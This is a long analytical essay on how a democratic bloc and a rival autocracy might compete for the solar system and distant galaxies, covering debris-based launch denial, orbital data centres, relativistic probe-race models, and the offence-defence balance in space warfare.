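In Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), Moorhouse concludes that debris would be a poor barrier to launches. He estimates that about one launch in two million would currently end in a fatal collision on the way out through low orbits. The risk is small because a rocket crosses these orbits in minutes, whereas a satellite stays in them for years. He calculates that even after a severe accidental build-up of debris, launching beyond Earth orbit would cost only about 28% more, because some rockets would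 be lost and need replacing.

A 28% increase in launch costs would hardly affect the division of the solar system. A follower with a fixed budget could launch about a fifth less machinery, which would set it back by roughly a third of the time industry takes to double. That is about four months if industry doubles every year and eleven days if it doubles every month. Launch costs would matter much less once the follower's machines were copying themselves from local material.

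Moorhouse expects that about a million tonnes of orbital debris, in the worst mix of sizes and altitudes, would make launches unfeasible without better shielding or ways to avoid it. He worries more about deliberate attempts to close off space than about accidents, but he thinks it more likely than not that shielding would eventually let rockets through. Such an attempt would also be hard to make quickly or in secret, and other countries would have strong reasons to stop it.

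Moorhouse calls his work a rough research note and says he is very uncertain about several key numbers, including how well shields would work against the worst kinds of debris. He also leaves out attacks on rockets and launch sites, which he thinks could be far more effective.

Satellites would suffer much more damage than departing rockets. Governments use satellites in low orbits to check whether others are keeping arms agreements. A power that lost these satellites would know less about what its rivals were building and launching.

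A regional autocracy would have particular trouble blocking its rivals' launches, because most of its people, factories and launch sites would still be on Earth, within reach of the countries it was trying to trap there. If it were strong enough to ignore those countries, it probably wouldn't need to block their rockets. Moorhouse notes that a power could take most of the resources beyond Earth without blocking anyone, by growing faster than everyone else. Keeping space open to all would therefore not ensure that several powers got a share.

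### How near the first steps are

Orbital data centres, which are groups of satellites that run AI chips on solar power, are the closest thing to heavy industry in space. In November 2025, Google announced a project to build one, and in early 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to operate up to a million such satellites. A Chinese project, the Three-Body Computing Constellation, has 12 working satellites and has run one of Alibaba's AI models in orbit.

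According to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), the main attraction of orbital data centers is energy. A solar panel in the right orbit produces three to five times as much as the same panel at a good site on Earth. The main obstacle is the cost of launch, about $1,500 a kilogram. At about $250 a kilogram, solar power in orbit would cost the same as power from an off-grid site on Earth, and at about $50 it would be cheaper than any source now available there. The analysis finds that cooling should take up just 2–5% of the total cost, though many people assume it would be a fatal problem because heat can leave a satellite only as radiation. However, nobody has used radiators as good as those the analysis assumes on that scale.

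Whether orbital data centres can soon compete with those on Earth depends on Starship, SpaceX's large reusable rocket. If its development stays roughly on schedule, they could compete within three to five years. Forethought doubts that they will hold a meaningful share of the world's computing power before 2030, but thinks they might account for much of the new capacity built in the 2030s. These forecasts assume that transformative AI doesn't arrive first. It might speed up the move into space, or delay it if a country trying to grow quickly first burned all the oil and gas it could find on Earth.

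Collecting enough energy to start a swarm is relatively easy. Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury schedule begins with a square kilometre of panels, which would produce about 3 billion watts in full sunlight. The world's data centres are expected to need around 200 billion watts by 2030. If companies put even a few per cent of that in orbit, they would have more power there than the schedule starts with.

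Computing hardware in orbit would still be a long way from machines that copy themselves and could build a chip factory on an asteroid. People on Earth would make every chip and panel. Forethought's cost model assumes that nobody would go up even to replace broken chips. About 9% of the chips fail each year in the model, so the owner has to launch perhaps 38% more supporting hardware over five years to compensate.

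Mining is even further behind. Two companies, AstroForge and Karman+, have each raised tens of millions of dollars to mine asteroids. But Japan's Hayabusa2 mission brought back about 5 grams of asteroid material, and NASA's OSIRIS-REx brought back about 120 grams. Large operations on the Moon aren't close either. At the start of 2026, the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) reported that NASA planned to land people there again in 2027 or 2028.

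Today's space companies could affect who gets ahead later. Ordinary satellites don't copy themselves, but the factories and rockets behind them could build and launch the first machines that do. If one power could launch a thousand times as much of this machinery as another when it became available, it would start about ten doublings ahead. The later transformative AI arrives, the more time such differences have to build up.

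The American company SpaceX currently leads in launch. Forethought's assessment describes the company's Starship as the only vehicle on course for the necessary price and number of flights, with competitors years behind. SpaceX also bought the AI developer xAI, so it now has both the leading rocket and a major AI laboratory. But China makes most of the world's solar panels, which orbital industry would need in vast numbers, and Chinese companies have begun to land reusable rockets.

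If self-copying machines arrived in the next few years, China might therefore be able to build many but launch relatively few. It could keep expanding on Earth while it improved its rockets. It would have about a decade before catching up became seriously difficult if doublings were yearly, but less than a year if they were monthly.

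## Who wins a race to other stars and galaxies

Suppose neither power shuts the other out of the solar system, and the autocracy still holds 30% of the solar system's resources when both are ready to send probes to other stars. The basic result of Sandberg's 2018 paper on this kind of race implies that the autocracy could end up with no galaxies, rather than the roughly 30% that its share of resources might suggest.

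### Why the richer power can reach every target first

Sandberg considers two groups that start from the same place at the same time and want to claim as much as possible. He assumes that both have reached technological maturity, so neither has anything important left to invent. They can turn matter entirely into energy, aim accurately at distant galaxies, and build probes that copy themselves on arrival. Nothing can travel faster than light. He also assumes that whoever settles a place first keeps it.

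Suppose a group has resources with a total mass of $R$. It makes a mass $M$ of this into probes and turns the rest into energy to launch them. The kinetic energy of the probes is $(\gamma - 1)Mc^2$, where $\gamma$ (the Lorentz factor) is 1 for an object at rest and grows without limit as its speed approaches that of light. Setting this equal to the available energy, $(R - M)c^2$, gives

$$\gamma = \frac{R}{M} \qquad\qquad v = c\sqrt{1 - \frac{M^2}{R^2}}$$

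The richer group can copy the poorer group's plan, sending the same mass of probes to the same places, and use its remaining resources to make them faster. With a 70–30 split, the democracies' $\gamma$ is always 7/3 times the autocracy's. The table shows the effect on a trip of a million light-years, ignoring the expansion of space.

| Autocracy's γ | Autocracy's speed (share of light speed) | Democracies' γ | Democracies' speed | Democracies arrive earlier by |
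|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.6% | 4.7 | 97.7% | 131,000 years |
| 10 | 99.5% | 23 | 99.9% | 4,100 years |
| 100 | 99.995% | 233 | 99.999% | 41 years |

In every row the democracies reach every target first, so the autocracy gets none of the galaxies despite having 30% of the resources. Even with 49% it would get none, because its probes would still arrive second everywhere. If it sent them at a $\gamma$ of 2, probes from democracies with 51% would arrive about 14,500 years earlier over a distance of a million light-years.

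The margin shrinks quickly as both sides put more energy into each probe, because both sides' probes approach the same limit, the speed of light. In the last row, an autocracy that launched 42 years before the democracies would win.

### When it pays to wait

A power that expects its probes to improve has to decide whether to launch now or later. If it launches now at speed $v_1$, it covers a distance $L$ in a time $L/v_1$. If it waits for a time $d$ and then launches at a higher speed $v_2$, it arrives after $d + L/v_2$. Waiting gets it there sooner if

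$$L\left(\frac{1}{v_1} - \frac{1}{v_2}\right) > d$$

A probe launched a year later still arrives first if it is faster by more than roughly one part in the number of years the trip takes. Over a billion light-years at close to light speed, that is one part in a billion. Suppose an autocracy sends a probe to the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, at 90% of light speed, and ten years later the democracies launch one at 91%. The democracies' probe arrives about 30,500 years earlier.

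A probe at 90% of light speed takes 4.7 years to reach the nearest star, and light takes 4.25, so no faster probe launched a year later could get there first. A small head start can therefore win nearby stars, but it matters little for other galaxies while probes are still getting faster.

Sandberg concludes that rational competitors might all wait until their technology is mature. If they do, the richer one wins everything, as in the table. The weaker one can foresee this, so it has a reason to launch early and in secret.

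The economist Robin Hanson also expects those who leave early to do badly, for somewhat different reasons. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), he models settlers who hop from star to star and finds that, under fairly general conditions, they shouldn't leave in earnest until growth at home slows. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he adds that while the economy near Earth is growing or innovating quickly, richer and more advanced expeditions could overrun anyone who left too soon. Once growth slows, catching the frontier becomes increasingly hard.

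### What changes at top speed

If both powers can build probes as fast as any will ever be, then $v_1 = v_2$, so the left side of the rule is zero and neither gains by waiting. A probe that leaves a day earlier arrives a day earlier, however far it goes, and extra energy can't change that.

Sandberg thinks there probably is a limit to how fast a probe can travel. One reason is that thin gas in space heats a fast probe. He calculates that a cube one metre across would reach about 1,800 kelvin, the melting point of iron, at a $\gamma$ of 12 (99.7% of light speed). A rod one metre long and one square centimetre in cross-section could reach a $\gamma$ of 96 (99.995%). Dust also limits speed, though heavier probes can survive larger grains.

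These limits depend on design, so two powers have the same top speed only if they are about equally good at engineering. On a trip of 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of the Milky Way, the rod would arrive more than 300 years before the cube. That is much longer than any head start one present-day power is likely to have over another.

If the powers have equal designs, the value of a head start depends on how long it takes to launch everything. Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion programme, which takes six hours with the Sun's full output, would take an autocracy with 30% of that output 20 hours, so a one-year lead would be ample for it to claim everything. With the 500-ton replicator, the same programme would take the autocracy about 38,000 years, and a one-year lead would make almost no difference.

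A shared speed limit could also bring back proportional division. If both powers begin a long launch programme on the same day, each target goes to whichever sends a probe there first. The democracies can launch 70% of the probes and the autocracy 30%, so if they avoid aiming at the same places, they divide the galaxies in the same proportion. Sandberg's result that the richer side takes everything therefore holds only if that side can turn extra resources into extra speed.

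So the autocracy's best chance of taking nearly everything would be to reach the final speed limit first and launch immediately. Democracies might respond slowly, since their voters could reasonably want to debate whether anyone should settle billions of galaxies. If launching took hours, they could lose nearly all of those galaxies by debating for a year.

But neither side could easily know that it had reached the limit. A probe travelling a billion light-years at 99% of light speed arrives about 10 million years after light would. A rival that learned to travel much closer to light speed could therefore leave several million years later and still arrive first.

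### Winning the nearest stars first

A power with no rivals could save energy by sending slower probes to nearer places, so that all its probes arrived at about the same time. Sandberg's near-far example shows why this would be risky in a race.

Group 1 has 80% of the solar system's resources and group 2 has 20%. Both want to reach a destination 200 light-years away. Group 1 uses all its resources on a direct launch at 83% of light speed and arrives after 240 years. If group 2 does the same, it reaches only 55% of light speed and arrives after 361 years.

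Group 2 can instead spend a few years settling nearby stars and then use the resources there to launch a much faster probe. The volume it settles grows with the cube of the time it spends gathering, so its energy rises quickly. Sandberg assumes nearby space holds 0.004 solar systems' worth of resources per cubic light-year. With the best timing, group 2 arrives after 214 years and beats group 1 by 26 years. It loses if it gathers for less than 7 years, because it has too little energy, or for more than 40, because group 1's head start is too large.

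Sandberg calls group 1's plan a major strategic mistake. Group 1 could have sent faster probes to the same nearby stars, claimed them, and launched its distant probes from there. The near-far strategy helps a weaker power only if the stronger one is careless or slow.

The example also assumes that settlers can use a star's resources almost immediately, but Armstrong and Sandberg estimated a delay of about 40 years. Light takes 200 years to cover the distance, so with that delay group 2 couldn't arrive before year 240 and would gain nothing from the strategy. Over longer distances the delay hardly matters. If the destination were 2 million light-years away, group 2 could gather resources for nearly 390,000 years, leave at 99% of light speed, and still arrive first.

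Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, compares alien civilisations that differ in how fast their probes travel and how long they take to develop what they reach. A civilisation that is faster at both always ends up controlling more space on average. If one travels faster and the other develops faster, the leader can change over time. This suggests that a power could partly make up for slow probes by building industry quickly, though Olson's civilisations, unlike two powers on Earth, start in different places.

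A weaker power has a better chance if it launches first, because a faster probe gains little time over the short distances to nearby stars. At the speeds in Sandberg's example, the richer side's probe gains only about six years over 10 light-years. If group 2 launched seven years early, it would reach every star within that distance first. By Sandberg's estimate, those stars hold about 17 solar systems' worth of resources, 85 times what group 2 started with. Group 2 would then be the richer side in every later race, provided it could hold and develop what it had claimed before group 1 settled the stars farther out.

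A head start could help a power reach distant galaxies by winning it the resources to launch much faster probes later, though it does little for a probe sent straight there. An autocracy that fell behind in the solar system would need to get this head start while it still had the resources to launch anything.

### How speed limits reach

Speed also determines which galaxies a power can ever reach. Cosmic expansion slows a coasting probe, but one that stops at a galaxy along the way, refuels and leaves at its original speed can get much farther.

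Sandberg calculates that a probe travelling at half the speed of light can reach 1.24 billion parsecs from a single launch (a parsec is about 3.26 light-years). Stopping every billion years increases this to 2.31 billion. The limit for a craft travelling at the speed of light is 4.71 billion. Volume rises with the cube of distance, so the differences in territory are much larger than the differences in distance.

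| Speed (share of light speed) | Share of the reachable volume, single launch | Share with regular refuelling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 12% |
| 80% | 12% | 50% |
| 99% | About 65% | Up to 97% |

The single-launch figure for probes travelling at 99% of light speed comes from the number of galaxies that Armstrong and Sandberg expected such probes to reach. Refuelling helps slower probes most, and it takes few resources because each stop has to relaunch only one probe and perhaps a few spares.

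Suppose the democracies' probes travel at 80% of light speed and the autocracy's at 50%, and both refuel. The democracies can reach half of the reachable universe by volume and the autocracy only 12%. About 38% is therefore open only to the democracies, even if they are in no hurry to settle it. Refuelling would help the autocracy more than a large increase in speed, since a probe launched at 80% that never refuels gets only as far as one that travels at 50% and refuels regularly.

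Sandberg points out that a group can permanently outrun its rivals by settling places they can no longer reach. A slower group could also do this with a big enough head start, but for rivals on Earth the head start would have to be enormous. By Ord's figures, a ten-year lead at equal speed would put at most about 30 galaxies beyond a rival's reach.

Aliens might set a closer limit. If they are also expanding, Sandberg suggests aiming mainly for the distance at which humans would expect to meet them, because nearer regions are small and aliens will probably have taken the farther ones. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) describes a model in which aggressively expanding civilisations are around a billion light-years away. If aliens held everything beyond that distance, only about 4 million galaxies would be left for all of Earth's powers. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion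 Filter* (2026) notes that a survey for waste heat found no obvious case of a civilisation using most of a galaxy's starlight, although this doesn't rule out quieter expansion. Alien neighbours would reduce the total available to both powers, but wouldn't obviously change how they divided the rest.

### What a weaker power could try

The weaker side could give up on some targets and send faster probes to the rest. If the democracies spread their resources evenly over all the galaxies, an autocracy with 30% of the total resources could outpace them at up to 3/7 (43%) of the galaxies, which is more than its starting share.

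However, if the democracies knew which galaxies the autocracy had chosen, they could win those by committing slightly more resources to them than it did, and still have more than half of their own resources left for the rest. Sandberg therefore expects secrecy and random choices to be important.

Game theorists have studied a similar problem called Colonel Blotto. Two commanders secretly divide their troops among many battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. If both play as well as possible, a commander with 30% of the troops wins about 21% of the battlefields on average. If the race to the galaxies worked the same way, keeping its targets secret would raise the autocracy's expected share from nothing to about 21%, which is still less than a proportional share.

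But the launch would have to stay secret for a long time. Suppose the autocracy sends a probe to Andromeda at 97% of light speed and the democracies can manage 98%. The democracies could discover the launch 26,000 years later and still overtake the probe, so they wouldn't need very good telescopes. A surprise launch works much better once the autocracy's probes are too fast to overtake.

When both sides' probes travel at the speed limit, Sandberg says, launching might become a bet that one's own probe arrives slightly sooner or that the rival's fails on the way. It could then be worth launching probes that will probably be lost. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson likewise suggests that settlers might send faster and riskier probes on longer and longer journeys for a chance to reach a vast empty region first.

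Armstrong and Sandberg's design sends 40 probes to each of the farthest galaxies. If losses are random and one probe in 31 survives, there is about a 28% chance that all 40 fail. An autocracy that gambled on sending 40 of its own to each of these galaxies, even a little late, would get about 20% of them.

The democracies could mostly prevent this by sending 160 probes to each galaxy, which would cut the chance of losing all of them to about 0.6%. In the antimatter case with a 30-gram replicator, that would take about nine hours of the Sun's output instead of 2.3 hours. Sandberg expects the richer side to use its surplus this way, securing the reliable targets and leaving its rival with the risky ones.

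The weaker side might gain more from better engineering. If probes are lost at a constant rate, halving that rate reduces the number needed to its square root, from 31 to about six. The same rule holds in Hanson's 1998 model, where a million probes that can penetrate twice as far are equivalent to a trillion ordinary ones. A power with 30% of the resources could therefore get far more probes to their destinations than a richer rival with worse shielding.

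Finally, a slower power could live off what the fast one leaves behind, since Hanson expects the first settlers in a race to take whatever they can exploit quickly and move on. But if the second group travels at less than 79% of the first group's speed, it will cover less than half as much volume as the first group does in the same time, since 0.79 cubed is about 0.49. It might also find the best places occupied. In his 2008 essay, Hanson argues that even a few settlers who stay behind at rare sites could repopulate the surrounding region fairly quickly.

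### Whether racing would waste the prize

Hanson's title refers to a worry that competition would destroy much of what the competitors are trying to win. In his model, nobody enforces property rights in unsettled places, and settlers stop many times on the way out to launch more probes. Anyone who spends resources on something other than speed falls behind, so after enough stops only the fastest strategies remain at the frontier. He compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

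At this frontier, each colony can launch a huge number of probes, but on average only one survives to found another colony. If more survived, some settlers could move faster by accepting greater losses, and they would become the new frontier. Settlers who fall behind are under similar pressure, and in the 2008 essay they take increasingly desperate risks to catch up.

Sandberg finds much less waste. The resources needed for higher speeds grow roughly in proportion to $\gamma$, while the volume of a region grows with the cube of its radius. Reaching a $\gamma$ of 100 million, far beyond any speed he thinks practical, would therefore require gathering resources from a region only 464 times wider than for a $\gamma$ of 2. One solar system can supply enough for a $\gamma$ of 2, so the extreme case would use up at most about 100 million solar systems, less than a thousandth of the Milky Way.

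At more realistic speeds the cost is tiny. By Sandberg's formula, one solar system's worth of matter and energy could send about 54,000 tonnes of probes at 96% of light speed to each of 10²² stars. (His paper gives a tenth of this figure, apparently by mistake.)

The main disagreement is over how many times settlers would need to stop. Suppose two equal powers each own half a galaxy and race for a second one, and each power's chance of winning equals its share of what they both spend. Each does best by spending a quarter of a galaxy's resources, so together they burn half the value of the prize. If every new galaxy led to another race like this, the waste would be enormous. But if the powers launched probes to all the galaxies directly from the solar system, they could burn at most one solar system's resources in a race for billions of galaxies.

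Hanson assumes that no probe can reliably and rapidly travel a million light-years in one trip, whereas Armstrong and Sandberg's probes cross billions of light-years. If such long trips are possible, there are too few rounds of competition for the resource-burning race he describes to spread far. Dust might make them impossible, though, and Armstrong and Sandberg are unsure about its effect. Hanson also never estimates what fraction of all resources the race would consume. His model leaves large amounts of matter and starlight unused, so the loss might be small even if he is right about the settlers' behaviour.

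The computer engineer Wei Dai raised another objection in 1998, suggesting that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between competing regions. Hanson (1998) replied in an email headed *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* that he doubted the interiors would stay untouched for long, but that someone would need to work out a model to find out. The objection seems stronger with only two powers, since each could control a huge region and face its rival only along their border.

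Racing also wouldn't force a power to give up its other goals. Its probes could expand as fast as possible until nothing was left to claim, and only then start building what the power wanted. The instructions for this would add almost nothing to a probe's mass. Even if they slowed it by one part in a trillion, it would fall behind by only a hundredth of a light-year over 10 billion light-years. A ruler who cared only about expansion would therefore have little advantage in speed over democracies that had other plans for their galaxies but were willing to wait.

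Sandberg still thinks a race could be very wasteful in some circumstances. At the speed limit, each side might keep adding probes to improve its odds, which could use up any amount of resources. He also worries about conflict and about settlers using resources too early. He cites an estimate that using resources now instead of in the far future could reduce what can be done with them by a factor of up to 10³⁰. Once settlers are too far apart to coordinate, nobody can correct bad rules, so the powers would need to agree on good ones before launch.

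If racing really would waste much of the resources at stake, both powers would gain from agreeing not to race. The one that cared less about the waste would have more bargaining power, because it could more believably threaten to race anyway. An autocrat who wanted only a few galaxies, and didn't mind what happened to the rest, might get a larger share by bargaining than by racing.

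## Whether the first to arrive can hold what they claim

Reaching a galaxy first is worth little if a rival can take it later. An autocracy that settled 30% of the reachable galaxies (6 billion) could keep them all indefinitely if defending a galaxy took far fewer resources than capturing one. If galaxies were easy to capture, each power's initial share would matter less than which power was strongest a million years later.

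A situation is *defence-dominant* when holding something requires far fewer resources than taking it. In his essay on path-dependence for Forethought, MacAskill argues that if star systems were like this, the first allocation could last indefinitely. Owners might trade stars or give them away, but the final pattern would still depend heavily on the starting one. He also notes that defenders have never kept such an advantage for long. Castles and trenches worked until attackers found ways to overcome them. A division of space would be permanent only if defence kept its advantage through every important invention still to come.

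### War between galaxies

The AI researcher Beren Millidge has analysed how a war between galaxies might go, and Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours presented the analysis to a wider audience in 2026. Millidge imagines one civilisation that fills the Milky Way and another that fills Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. Each can use the energy of all its stars and has invented everything useful. The attacker could use beams, fast projectiles or invasion fleets.

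A laser beam travels at the speed of light, so its target gets no warning. By Wiblin's figures, lasers across a galaxy could deliver 10³⁵ watts to a single planet, enough to blow the Earth apart in about a millisecond.

But the attacker has to aim using very old information. Someone in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and their beam takes another 2.5 million years to reach it. The attacker can predict where stars and planets will be after 5 million years, but not where a habitat will be if it moves at random. If a habitat in open space changed its speed by one metre per second, over those 5 million years it would drift about 1,000 times the distance between the Earth and the Sun from its expected position.

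Beams also spread out as they travel. A laser of width $D$ and wavelength $\lambda$ makes a spot at distance $L$ whose width is about

$$s = 1.22\,\frac{\lambda L}{D}$$

*The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026), a blog post, uses this formula to argue that beams are dangerous between stars but too weak between galaxies. It calculates that a one-kilometre infrared laser would make a spot three light-years wide at Andromeda's distance. The correct width is about 29 billion kilometres, a thousandth of that, so the beam would be a million times as intense as the post suggests.

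Focusing a laser from Andromeda onto an Earth-sized area would take an array about 2.3 million kilometres across, six times the distance to the Moon. A Dyson swarm is much wider, so a beam this narrow is physically possible if enough collectors can work together as one laser, though any gaps between them would send much of the power astray. Even then, an attacker would need about 600 trillion shots to cover everywhere a drifting habitat might be.

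A projectile can correct its aim on the way. At 90% of light speed, each kilogram carries as much energy as 28 million tons of TNT, so it doesn't need a warhead. It can carry sensors and small thrusters, survey the enemy galaxy as it approaches, and steer towards whatever it finds. However, it travels more slowly than the light from its own launch, so a defender who sees the launch gets a warning of

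$$\frac{L}{v} - \frac{L}{c}$$

where $v$ is the projectile's speed. The table shows how distance changes the attacker's problems.

| Distance | Age of attacker's information when a beam arrives | Width of beam from a one-kilometre laser | Warning of projectile at 90% of light speed | Warning at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One light-hour | 2 hours | 1.3 km | 7 minutes | 36 seconds |
| Nearest star (4.25 light-years) | 8.5 years | 49,000 km | 6 months | 16 days |
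| 100 light-years | 200 years | 1.2 million km | 11 years | 1 year |
| Andromeda | 5 million years | 29 billion km | 280,000 years | 25,000 years |

The defender can deflect the projectile instead of destroying it. A laser can vaporise part of its surface, and the escaping vapour pushes it sideways. Giving it a sideways speed of 100 metres per second takes on the order of ten thousand joules per kilogram, plus whatever energy the laser wastes. Launching it took more than 10¹⁷ joules per kilogram. The projectile can steer back, but only until it runs out of fuel.

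Finding the projectile is harder, because an attacker would keep it cold and dark and might have it split into many pieces near the target. Once it entered a galaxy, though, collisions with thin gas would heat it. By Sandberg's figures, a one-metre cube at 87% of light speed would reach about 600 kelvin and glow in the infrared. Defenders could also spread dust along the likely routes to slow projectiles down and make them easier to see.

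Invasion fleets have the worst prospects. They must carry fuel to stop, and a large fleet might spend thousands of years slowing down with its exhaust pointed at the defenders, which would warn them of the attack. On arrival, it would face an enemy with a galaxy's worth of industry nearby. A few small self-replicating probes might get past the defenses and build an army from local material, so the defender would have to stop nearly all of them.

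Wiblin concludes that a prepared civilisation would be extremely hard to dislodge, and that an attacker would lose more than it could hope to gain. He expects a "stable patchwork" in which each galaxy belongs to whoever settled it first.

### What a safe galaxy would have to give up

This conclusion assumes that the defender has made itself hard to hit. Wiblin recommends taking the hydrogen out of stars and sharing it among billions of fusion-powered habitats that move at random. Attacking such a civilisation would be, in Millidge's phrase, "like trying to punch holes in a fog". But spreading out would make the defender somewhat less efficient and slow communication between its parts.

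A civilisation that kept its Dyson swarms would be much easier to hurt. If the swarm Armstrong and Sandberg propose building from Mercury were all iron, melting it would take about 2 × 10²⁹ joules. A rival swarm around a similar star, converting a third of the starlight into beam power, could deliver that energy in about 25 minutes if the whole beam hit the target. The target swarm would have taken decades to build, and its collectors' predictable orbits would make them easier to hit.

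The attacker might not have to melt most of the swarm. Its collectors need constant steering to avoid one another, and Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) describes research suggesting that if a swarm were abandoned, the collectors would soon start hitting one another. Disabling the steering for long enough could presumably have the same effect.

In the discussion of a 2025 talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, one commenter estimated an 80% or so chance that space combat favours the defender. The commenter acknowledged that the most efficient large structures might be soft targets, in which case defence would require using less efficient ones. A defender could compromise by collecting energy from an expendable swarm and keeping spare factories and weapons elsewhere.

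A physics review of Millidge's essay, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, also finds that several steps in the argument fail, though its conclusion may still be correct. For example, Millidge suggests sheltering behind a massive black hole, but the black hole's gravity would bend passing light and focus some of it on the shelter.

One reader of Wiblin's presentation made the broader objection that it gives an almost unimaginably advanced civilisation the lasers, bullets and ships of the 2020s. Wormholes or faster-than-light travel would remove the long delays that protect the defender, though they might also let the defender bring in help. The objection is a good reason to be less confident about the whole analysis. But the attacker relies on old information only because of the speed of light, so new inventions are probably less likely to overturn that part of the analysis than any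 other.

Another reader asked what would happen if an attacker with far more industry sent too many projectiles for the defender to stop. The analysis mostly doesn't cover this case because it compares two roughly equal galaxies, but rival powers from Earth might be very unequal.

### Whether conquest could still pay

The space-governance researcher who argued that one power could take the Sun also offers a number for this, in *3 stages of competition for the long term future*. The researcher guesses that a star system with a Dyson swarm could hold off an attack by spending a fifth as much as the attacker, and perhaps only a twentieth. No model or experiment lies behind either figure, but the researcher does give reasons for expecting defence to be cheaper:

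- A cloud of debris around the system could absorb the first shots and warn the defender to move its collectors.
- The defender can respond immediately with local energy and material, while the attacker has to send everything across interstellar space.
- An attacker 100 light-years away can't learn whether a strike succeeded until a century after it lands. By then the defender may have rebuilt.
- Even a defender that loses its whole swarm might have craft waiting outside the system to come back and rebuild from the wreckage.

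A defender's 5-to-1 advantage wouldn't necessarily make conquest a net loss for the attacker. If a power used the full output of six stars for a thousand years to capture one star that would shine for another 5 billion years, it would use 6,000 years' worth of a star's output and gain 5 billion years' worth. On these numbers, the advantage protects the defender only from attackers too weak to win. An attacker strong enough to win would gain far more than it used, unless the war destroyed what it wanted or exposed it to attack elsewhere.

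The attacker can also choose where to fight. A power with six stars near an isolated enemy star could use all six to attack it, and the enemy's other stars might be too far away to help. This would leave the six stars undefended, so the attacker would have to be confident that nobody else was about to strike them.

Sandberg gives a different reason why invasion might not be worthwhile. A civilisation that can turn matter entirely into energy could waste its own resources before an invader could seize them, so the invader would have used a great deal of resources and gained nothing. He uses this scorched-earth argument to justify his assumption that nobody can take what someone else has claimed.

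A defender's threat to destroy its own resources is more believable than a threat to start a nuclear war over distant galaxies, because the defender would carry it out only when it was about to lose everything anyway. However, the defender might prefer to surrender if it could keep a tenth of its resources. Destroying them would also take time. Turning the whole Sun into energy would take about 15 million years even at a million times its present output, so an invader that won quickly would capture nearly all of it. A defender might do better by threatening to scatter the material, though the invader could then try to collect it.

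Sandberg notes that scorched earth also fails against invaders who want something other than resources. A power that hated its rival's ideology might welcome the rival burning its own stars. Another might accept huge losses to stop a regime from torturing people. Wiblin thinks such attackers could often get what they wanted with smaller losses by negotiating. That is plausible when they want to change one policy, but much less so when they want to destroy the other side.

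### Settlements that have only just begun

A probe that has just landed has no galaxy-wide sensors, spare factories or scattered habitats. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* predicts that fights between spacecraft at this stage would strongly favour the attacker. Building a basic swarm might take about 20 years, after which the balance would shift towards defence.

How fast a settlement grows matters because rivals may arrive close together. If both powers' probes travel at top speed, an autocracy that launches a year before its rival also arrives a year before it. If the settlement's machines doubled every month during that year, it would probably win easily, but if they doubled only every 8.5 months, its advantage would be much smaller.

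The newcomer has to slow down, which might reveal its presence, but it might not have to fight. It could land on a different asteroid and start copying itself there. The two powers might then divide the system, or fight over it once each had something worth defending.

A richer power could also send more probes to each destination. If the democracies sent ten probes for every one the autocracy sent, they might overwhelm settlements established slightly earlier. A short head start would therefore be worth much less than in a model where the first probe to land owns everything around it. The head start needed to secure a claim depends on how quickly a settlement can arm itself, and nobody has good estimates of that.

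### Why military writers often favour attack

Much of the military writing on space is about satellites in Earth orbit, where everything is close together and attacks can arrive in minutes. In *Offensive Dominance in Space* (2024), Goodman, a major in the US Space Force, argues that conditions there increasingly favour attackers because satellites are cheap to destroy, spacecraft are becoming more manoeuvrable, and better tracking means they cannot hide.

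His main example is from 2008, when the US destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile. The operation cost $40 million to $60 million, and the satellite was worth hundreds of millions, so he puts the ratio of attack to defence costs at about 1 to 4. He also points out that the 24 satellites needed for worldwide GPS would cost about $12 billion, while a $420 radio can stop a nearby drone from using their signals.

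These figures show that satellites are vulnerable, but they don't measure the cost of defending them. The satellite shot down in 2008 wasn't defending itself, and nearly all its cost was for its ordinary job. Goodman also uses "offence dominant" to mean that attack is easier than usual, even if defence is still easier than attack. And a power that wants a larger share of space has to take and keep resources, which destroying a satellite doesn't achieve.

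Kleitz (2025) argues in *In Defense of Space Offense* that space removes most of the advantages that defenders have on Earth, where they can hide, fortify their positions and fight near their supplies, while attackers tend to lose strength as they advance. The best defence would then be an immediate counterattack, which he calls a "parallel offensive". An article in *Small Wars Journal* adds that an attacker can choose when and where to fight, or occupy a useful position before anyone else claims it.

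Other strategists disagree about whether defence has the advantage even in Earth orbit. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz thought defence was the stronger form of war on land, but Kleitz argues that this doesn't carry over to space. An article in The Space Review uses Clausewitz to argue for putting defence at the centre of space strategy. The strategist Klein thinks satellites are vulnerable because their owners have prepared badly, according to a reader's notes on his book *Space Warfare*. He recommends tougher satellites, better tracking and the ability to strike back. A 2025 review from NDU Press describes another of his proposals, autonomous "Guardian Angels" that would fly beside a valuable satellite to protect it.

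Kleitz claims that space removes the defender's supply advantage. This is reasonable near the Earth, where both sides launch from the same planet, but wrong for a war between stars, where the defender can draw on a whole star and the attacker's nearest factory may be light-years away. The military writers and Millidge could therefore both be right about the distances they have in mind.

### The solar system as the dangerous middle

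Dividing the Sun's energy would be much less secure than dividing distant galaxies. A one-kilometre laser near the Sun makes a spot only about 180 metres wide at the Earth's distance, and its owner's information about the target is about 16 minutes old when the beam arrives. Large collectors can't do much to get out of the way in that time.

Two rival swarms could therefore wreck each other very quickly. Destroying solar collectors doesn't harm the Sun, so the winner would still get what they were fighting over. That gives both sides a reason to strike first, especially if one is about to pull ahead.

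The loser of the first exchange might still be able to retaliate. Light takes more than six minutes to cross Mercury's orbit, so automatic weapons on the far side of a swarm would have time to fire back, and others could hide among the asteroids. Wreckage from one swarm might also destroy the other. Peace in the solar system would then depend on each side's fear of retaliation, as it does between nuclear powers on Earth. It would be less reliable than peace between powers that could easily block each other's attacks.

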